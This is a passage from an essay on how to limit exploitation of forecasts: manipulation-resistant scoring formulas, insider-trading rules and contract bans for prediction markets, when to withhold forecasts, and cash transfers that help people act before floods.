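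Ederer and colleagues find that this sort of secrecy is most likely to be worthwhile when the employer needs both tasks done, the employee only slightly prefers one of them, and he is fairly averse to risk. But secrecy exposes him to more risk for the same work, so he will want higher pay. Secrecy may also deter the wrong people when the players are unequal. A fund that makes thousands of bets cares little about the risk in any one of them, but a family trying to get a child into school may care a great deal.

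Secrecy also makes it harder for people to challenge mistakes in their own scores. If the formula leaks to a few people, they gain an advantage over everyone who obeyed the rules. The Bureau of Labor Statistics economist's emails to "super users" gave them this kind of advantage.

A publisher can design a formula to withstand gaming instead of hiding it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested this in Kenya, where lenders use phone data to decide who gets a small loan. More than 1,500 people installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers first paid them to change habits, such as how many texts they sent, to find out how hard each habit was to change. Later, they paid people if a formula classified them as a certain type, such as high earners, and told some of them how the formula worked.

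Ordinary machine learning gives weight to any habit that predicts well in past data. The researchers' method also accounts for how easily people can fake the habit. People can easily send more texts, for example, so texting may be a poor guide once they know it counts. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), which describes the experiment, reports that the new method made more accurate decisions than the ordinary one when people knew the formulas.

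This is better evidence than a model alone, but the payments were small, and someone who wanted a large loan would try harder to change the result. A publisher would also need to measure how hard each input is to fake. If nobody tried to game the formula, it would be less accurate than an ordinary one.

### Who may bet

Soon after the Holmes scandal, Congress made it a crime for federal employees to leak unpublished crop figures or trade on them. The maximum penalty is now ten years in prison. In 2010, Congress went further and banned federal employees from using any confidential government information to trade commodity contracts. Lawyers call this the "Eddie Murphy rule", after the star of *Trading Places*, a film about a stolen orange crop report.

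For most other people, enforcement has depended on whether they misused confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, according to Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026). Prosecutors used this approach in May 2026 against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer. They allege that he saw the company's unreleased list of the year's top searches and made about $1.2 million betting on it, according to The National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks*.

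A forecaster who bets on her own forecast before publishing it is harder to prosecute under this theory, because she is the source of the information. But banning everyone with better information from trading would go too far. A farmer knows more about her own harvest than the person who buys her wheat futures, and protecting farmers against falling prices is one of the main purposes of the futures market.

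Exchanges can set stricter rules than the law does, as The Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) points out. Kalshi compares its users' names with lists of paid campaign staff, who may not bet on elections. Kalshi's head of enforcement says in ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) that such checks have prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading. Kalshi says it opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first three months of 2026. These are the company's own figures, and they exclude any insiders it missed. A name check also won't catch a staff member who asks a friend to place the bet.

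The penalties may be too small. The New Republic's *Democrats Have a Plan to Ban Federal Officials From Prediction Markets* reports that Donald Trump's teleprompter operator won more than $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on the president's speeches. He had to give up the winnings and pay a $65,000 fine. With those penalties, someone sure of winning $100,000 would still make money on average if the chance of getting caught was below about 61%.

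The New Republic also describes a bill from two Democratic representatives, Jason Crow and Mike Levin. It would ban the president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices from prediction markets altogether, and stop lower-level federal officials from betting on political events. None of them could get around these limits by betting through a spouse, child or company. Penalties could include losing the winnings or a fine of up to $50,000 a bet, but the fine alone wouldn't deter someone with one very large bet.

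Forecasters who keep their bets could at least disclose them. In 1963, the US Supreme Court ruled that regulators could require such disclosure from Capital Gains Research Bureau, an investment newsletter with about 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960, the firm had bought shares shortly before recommending them, then sold at a profit after its readers pushed up the price.

Disclosure can backfire, however. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar. Advisers who had seen the jar up close helped them, and some earned more if the guess was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the volunteers didn't discount their advice enough. A note under an AI forecast saying that its publisher has bet on the event might have a similar effect. A ban on such bets would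 protect readers better, but it would remove income that could keep the forecasts free.

### Which contracts to allow

Some events are too easy to manipulate for anyone to bet on them safely. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* notes that contracts are especially open to manipulation when one person or a small group controls the event. Words in a speech are an obvious case. American law already bars regulated exchanges from listing contracts that are readily open to manipulation, but the exchange, which earns fees from the trading, is usually the first to judge whether a contract is.

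Congress has occasionally banned a whole market. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed in June, explains that the current legal definition of a commodity covers practically everything except onions and film box-office receipts. Congress banned onion futures in 1958 after two traders cornered the Chicago onion market. The 2010 exception for box-office receipts blocks futures that a film studio could use to advertise its own film.

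More recent restrictions focus on subjects many people find offensive or dangerous. On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a final version of its June proposal. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the rule gives the commission a framework for deciding when contracts on terrorism, assassination, war or gaming are against the public interest. It will take effect in 60 days. Under the June proposal, the commission would consider whether a contract's price provided useful information, whether the contract threatened the market's integrity, and whether the exchange could supervise it. KPMG (2026) noted that the proposal would let people trade a contract before the commission decided whether to ban it.

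The CFTC's final rule defines gaming as the game itself rather than betting. This supports the commission's claim that it, rather than the states, should regulate bets on sports. Courts are divided on that claim, and the Supreme Court may have to decide. In the same week, the commission proposed another rule to protect bettors from fraud and dishonest markets.

Congress may remove some of the commission's discretion. The CFTC can currently block contracts on war, terrorism or assassination but doesn't have to (The Block, *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts*, 2026). The DEATH BETS Act, which the Senate passed on 19 November, would ban those contracts, as well as contracts on US military operations and an individual's death. *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes it as the first bill on the industry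 to pass either chamber. The House must pass it before the session ends on 3 January, and a future commission couldn't reverse the ban by itself (This Week in Gambling, *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act*).

Such a ban would remove a temptation for soldiers and officials. The public would probably lose little, since insiders who bet hours before an attack give civilians hardly any warning. But some of the betting may move to foreign sites, where American regulators are less likely to catch anyone. Banning contracts by subject also leaves in place many of the contracts that are easiest to manipulate, including those on what a chief executive will say.

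Prediction-market contracts can be harder to manipulate if they cover a longer period. After Polymarket began to settle its five-minute Bitcoin contract on a 60-second average, most signs of late manipulation disappeared. A contract on whether an event will happen in a given month also reduces the value of secretly knowing the day, but it gives airlines and travellers less information about which day to avoid.

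### When to withhold a forecast

Withholding a forecast stops people from exploiting it, as long as they can't get it elsewhere. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, publishes the number of banks on its problem list but keeps their names secret, because naming a bank could start a run.

Whether secrecy helps depositors depends on the bank's condition. Suppose a bank owes $100 million to uninsured depositors. If it holds its loans until borrowers repay them, it will collect $105 million, but a hurried sale would raise only $80 million. Publishing a forecast of failure could force the sale and cost depositors $20 million.

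Now suppose so many of the loans are bad that together they are worth only $80 million, whatever the bank does. If the bank closes at once, every depositor gets back 80 cents on the dollar. But if large depositors with their own forecasts withdraw $40 million first, the owners of the other $60 million must share the remaining $40 million and get about 67 cents on the dollar. Keeping the regulator's forecast secret would then have helped better-informed depositors take $8 million from the rest. The historical bank records suggest that this second case is more typical of banks that fail, so regulators should be wary of assuming that secrecy protects small depositors.

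Cheap AI forecasters weaken the case for withholding forecasts that people can work out from public information. The case is stronger when a forecast relies on confidential data and only a few people can use it to prevent harm. For example, a forecast of which electrical substation would cause the worst blackout if attacked should go privately to the company that can protect the substation, because publishing it would help an attacker much more than it would help residents.

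The public also can't check a forecast while it is withheld. The Federal Reserve deals with this by releasing its Greenbook forecasts after about five years, which has let outside economists study their errors. A publisher could also post a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full text of the forecast, and release the text later. Anyone could then recalculate the code to check that the forecast hadn't changed. The text would need to include some random characters, or readers could discover a simple percentage by calculating the code for every possible value. Neither method stops an insider like Holmes from selling the forecast while it is still secret.

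### Helping people act on a forecast

People who receive a forecast in time may still lack the money or legal rights to use it. If home sellers could cancel a sale within two weeks, owners who had accepted a developer's low offer before reading the tram forecast could change their minds. But buyers would be less certain of completing a purchase, and might offer every seller a little less.

Money can help more than another warning. In July 2020, the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of roughly 23,000 households in Bangladesh after forecasts of severe flooding. In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021) compared these households with similar ones that the programme hadn't managed to reach. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood and were still eating better three months later.

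The researchers didn't assign the payments at random, and most of their results compare receiving money with receiving none. These results are therefore better evidence that the cash helped than that it had to arrive before the flood. Some early payments will go to places that don't flood, though poor families there can still use the money.

Paying people on the basis of a forecast gives them a new reason to distort it. A district official who wants the money could exaggerate the reading on a local river gauge. The payment programme could instead rely on gauges further upstream that someone else controls, but these will sometimes miss a flood caused by local rain.
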